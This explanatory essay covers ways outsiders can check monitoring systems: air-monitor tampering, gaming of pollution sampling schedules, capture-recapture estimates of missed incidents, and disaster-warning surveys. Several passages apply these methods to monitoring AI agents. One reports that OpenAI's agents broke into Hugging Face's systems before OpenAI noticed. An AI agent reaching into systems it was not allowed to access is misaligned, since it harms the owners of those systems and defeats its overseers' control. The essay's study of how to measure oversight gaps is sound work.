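Turiel and Kaufmann tested the method in two other settings. In Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect tampering, five pairs of neighbouring stations showed no significant excess. They also applied it to Xinyu and Xinyang, two mainland cities where the government had caught people tampering with monitors in September and October 2017 by stuffing cotton into sensors and spraying them with mist. The method flagged 106 hourly readings in Xinyu for those months, against about 71 expected, and 93 in Xinyang, against about 57.

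These checks make the excess of flagged hours fairly convincing. Another of their findings, that official stations under-reported mainly when pollution was high, has weaker support. The method flags an hour as under-reported when the embassy's reading is unusually high, so these flags would tend to coincide with high pollution even without tampering. Instruments could also account for some of the difference between the readings. *Synergy of AERONET and MODIS AOD products in the estimation of PM2.5* explains that Beijing's official instruments heated their filters, which can evaporate part of the particles, and that the embassy used a different type that read slightly higher.

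The flagged differences also had a tiny effect on the long-term average. Added together and spread over the whole period, they change it by only about 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre. This weakens the theory that officials were trying to lower their annual averages, though hiding a few very bad hours could still harm people who would otherwise have stayed indoors.

Nobody can repeat the comparison with current public data, because the US State Department stopped transmitting embassy readings in March 2025. CBS News reports that the last one available for Beijing is from 4 March. People who rely on an independent monitor may have no say in whether it continues. According to *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, the Beijing embassy's monitor had been the only public, independent source for checking the city's figures. Root reports that scientists in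 Bangkok had also used the US embassy's readings there to calibrate cheaper sensors.

### Watching from space on the days off

Many American air monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to change and send to a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets some of them run only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. The agency estimated in 1993 that such a site cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that ran daily.

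Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite estimates of how much airborne particles dim sunlight to check pollution on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle. The study covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's PM2.5 in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit.

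Ordinary weather is unrelated to the agency's schedule, and a six-day cycle puts monitoring days on every day of the week in turn. Zou also found no gap in places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule, such as around monitors that ran every day or monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When the agency retired a one-in-six-day monitor, the gap there closed because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days.

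Local governments may have contributed to the gap. They were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. This accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so factories probably contributed too. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, whose plants typically run well below capacity and can more easily move work to another day.

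The monitors in this study may all have been accurate, but their readings were misleading because they came from unusually clean days. Mu and colleagues, by contrast, found monitors that were not running on high-pollution days. If ground-level pollution showed the same 7% gap as the satellite data, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms would record about 14.6 and pass a limit of 15.

The satellite passes at about 10:30 in the morning and measures the whole column of air over squares ten kilometres wide, not only the air people breathe. Its readings would be poor evidence of whether one county broke the law on one day. But these errors should be much the same on monitored and unmonitored days, so they largely cancel out when Zou compares the two across thousands of cycles.

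More frequent monitoring seems to help. Around monitors that ran one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Random dates would be harder to game, but whoever prepares the filters has to know the dates in advance, and in many places that would be the local government.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

A satellite can measure the air every day, but no instrument records every disease outbreak or every misbehaving AI agent. Outsiders can still estimate how many incidents a system missed by comparing its records with a second list, even if that list is also incomplete. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

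Suppose a monitoring system lists 40 incidents in a year, an independent source lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The system caught 12 of the source's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its own 40 must be 40% of the total:

Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 are on neither.

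This estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 matches. If the system caught 12 of 30 sampled incidents, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, which puts the total between about 70 and 160 incidents. An outsider could report with some confidence that the system misses a large share of incidents, but not that it misses exactly 60.

The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

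- Both lists cover the same period and place and use the same definition of an incident.
- Someone can reliably tell when two entries describe the same incident. If three of the 12 matches went unnoticed, the estimate would rise to 133.
- Being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.
- Within at least one of the lists, every incident had the same chance of being included.

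The last two assumptions often fail together, because some incidents are much easier to notice than others. Suppose there were really 300 incidents, 60 of them conspicuous and 240 obscure. The system lists 30 conspicuous ones and 10 obscure ones, and the independent source lists 24 and 6. Even if the lists are otherwise unrelated, they will share about 12 incidents, almost all conspicuous. An outsider would have the same three numbers as before and again estimate a total of 100. That estimate implies that the system caught 40% of incidents, when it actually caught only 13%.

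When both lists favour conspicuous cases, the method underestimates the total and makes the system look better than it is. If a case on one list is less likely to appear on the other, for example because journalists don't report what an agency has already announced, the overlap is too small and the estimated total is too high.

Separate estimates for conspicuous and obscure incidents would reduce the error, but they require longer lists. In the example, the two lists would probably share no obscure incidents, so the formula would require dividing by zero. A third list can help show whether the first two are related. An outsider who has only two lists and suspects that both favour conspicuous incidents can honestly report the result only as a minimum number of incidents and a maximum catch rate.

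Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The obvious lists to compare would be the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports, and the OECD's incident monitor, which scans the news. They would share many entries because they draw on the same articles, and this overlap would produce a low estimate of the number of missing incidents. The overlap would show how thoroughly each list covers the news, but it would be very weak evidence about incidents that never reached a journalist.

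A better pair of lists would come from sources that detect incidents in different ways, such as a company's monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and complaints from outside companies whose computers the agents have accessed. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports was a simple version of this. The monitor had also flagged every case the employees reported, so the formula would estimate zero missed incidents, which is too low if both lists favoured obvious cases.

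### Who found it first

An even simpler measure is the share of incidents that outsiders discovered before the operator did. It requires only one list of incidents, provided that each entry records who first reported it.

US pipeline companies have to report to the federal government how spills of oil and other hazardous liquids were first detected. In 2012 the news organisation InsideClimate News examined ten years of these reports and found that remote leak sensors had first detected only 5% of spills. Employees at the site found 62% and members of the public 22%. Even among the largest spills, the sensors detected only about one in five.

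Whether that is a failure of monitoring depends on what counts as the system. If it includes employees who walk the line, the companies found about two-thirds of the spills themselves. If a company has told residents that its control room will detect leaks, the 5% is the relevant figure. Most sensors of this kind detect changes in pressure or flow, so a slow leak may be too small to detect even when they work properly.

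The best-known figures on computer intrusions come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Its *M-Trends 2026* reports that organisations themselves detected 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. They learned of the rest from someone else, such as the police, a security firm or the attackers, who often announce themselves with a ransom note. These organisations had all called in Mandiant, so they may not be typical.

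The measure can mislead because it leaves out every incident that nobody found. Suppose a company suffers 100 intrusions, detects 20, hears of another 20 from outsiders, and never learns about the remaining 60. Outsiders found half of the known cases. If they get better at looking and find 40, their share rises to 67%, even though the company's monitoring is no worse. If they stop looking, their share drops to zero and the company appears to catch everything.

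The share of intrusions that organisations detect themselves does not show how long discovery took. In Mandiant's cases, the median time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, even though organisations themselves detected a larger share of the intrusions. An outsider should ask for both figures.

A single incident discovered by outsiders can still be good evidence that monitoring is failing. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, which is hard to reconcile with effective monitoring of those agents. A low share of such incidents is much weaker evidence that monitoring works, especially in AI, where the people affected may not realise that an agent caused their problem or know which company runs it.

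### Asking people whether a warning reached them

For public warnings, the best independent source may be the people the warnings were meant to reach. Gallup conducts the World Risk Poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In the 2023 round, according to VOA, pollsters surveyed people aged 15 and over in 142 countries, online in China and by phone or in person elsewhere.

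Gallup's *Early Warnings Before Disasters* reports that 70% of people who had experienced a disaster in the previous five years had received at least one warning beforehand, a share no higher than a few years earlier. Over roughly the same time, a growing number of governments told the UN that they had a warning system. Both can be true because a new system may not yet reach many people, or may cover hazards that have not struck since it was introduced.

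VOA also reports from the poll that 74% of the most financially resilient people had received a warning, compared with 63% of the least resilient. A lack of phones does not explain most of the missing warnings, because 77% of those who had experienced a disaster without a warning owned a mobile phone, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Digital solutions for disaster resilience*. Many of them might have received an alert if their government had sent one to every phone in the area.

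When warnings save lives, surveys overstate the share of people who were warned, because the dead can't be surveyed. Suppose a flood strikes 1,000 people, half of whom were warned, and kills five of the warned and 100 of the unwarned. Of the 895 survivors, 495 were warned, so even a perfect survey would put the share at 55% instead of 50%. The error is usually slight, because most disasters kill a far smaller share of the people affected.

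Memory is probably a bigger problem. People may forget a text message from four years ago, or misremember a news report from after the flood as a warning. The 70% also gives equal weight to a warning five minutes before the water arrived and one the day before. For judging a particular system, it would be more useful to survey people a week after a disaster and ask when the warning came and what they did next.

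The foundation's 2026 report on the poll's warning data, *From Alert to Agency*, is about what turns a warning into action. The foundation's Global Safety Evidence Centre has also published a systematic review of whether early-warning systems reduce the harm from extreme weather. White writes in *Do early warning systems work?* that the researchers found about 25,000 studies and included only 111. The rest were not necessarily bad, since a broad search always brings up thousands of papers on other questions, but 111 is a small number for such a wide range of hazards and countries.

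White, who works for a partnership that promotes early warnings, writes that people in the field rarely question the assumption that better warnings save lives. White's answer to whether the systems work is "It depends". The poll cannot show whether they work, because the people who received warnings were also better off on average. They might have had sturdier houses or a car to leave in, and so been safer in the disaster even without a warning.
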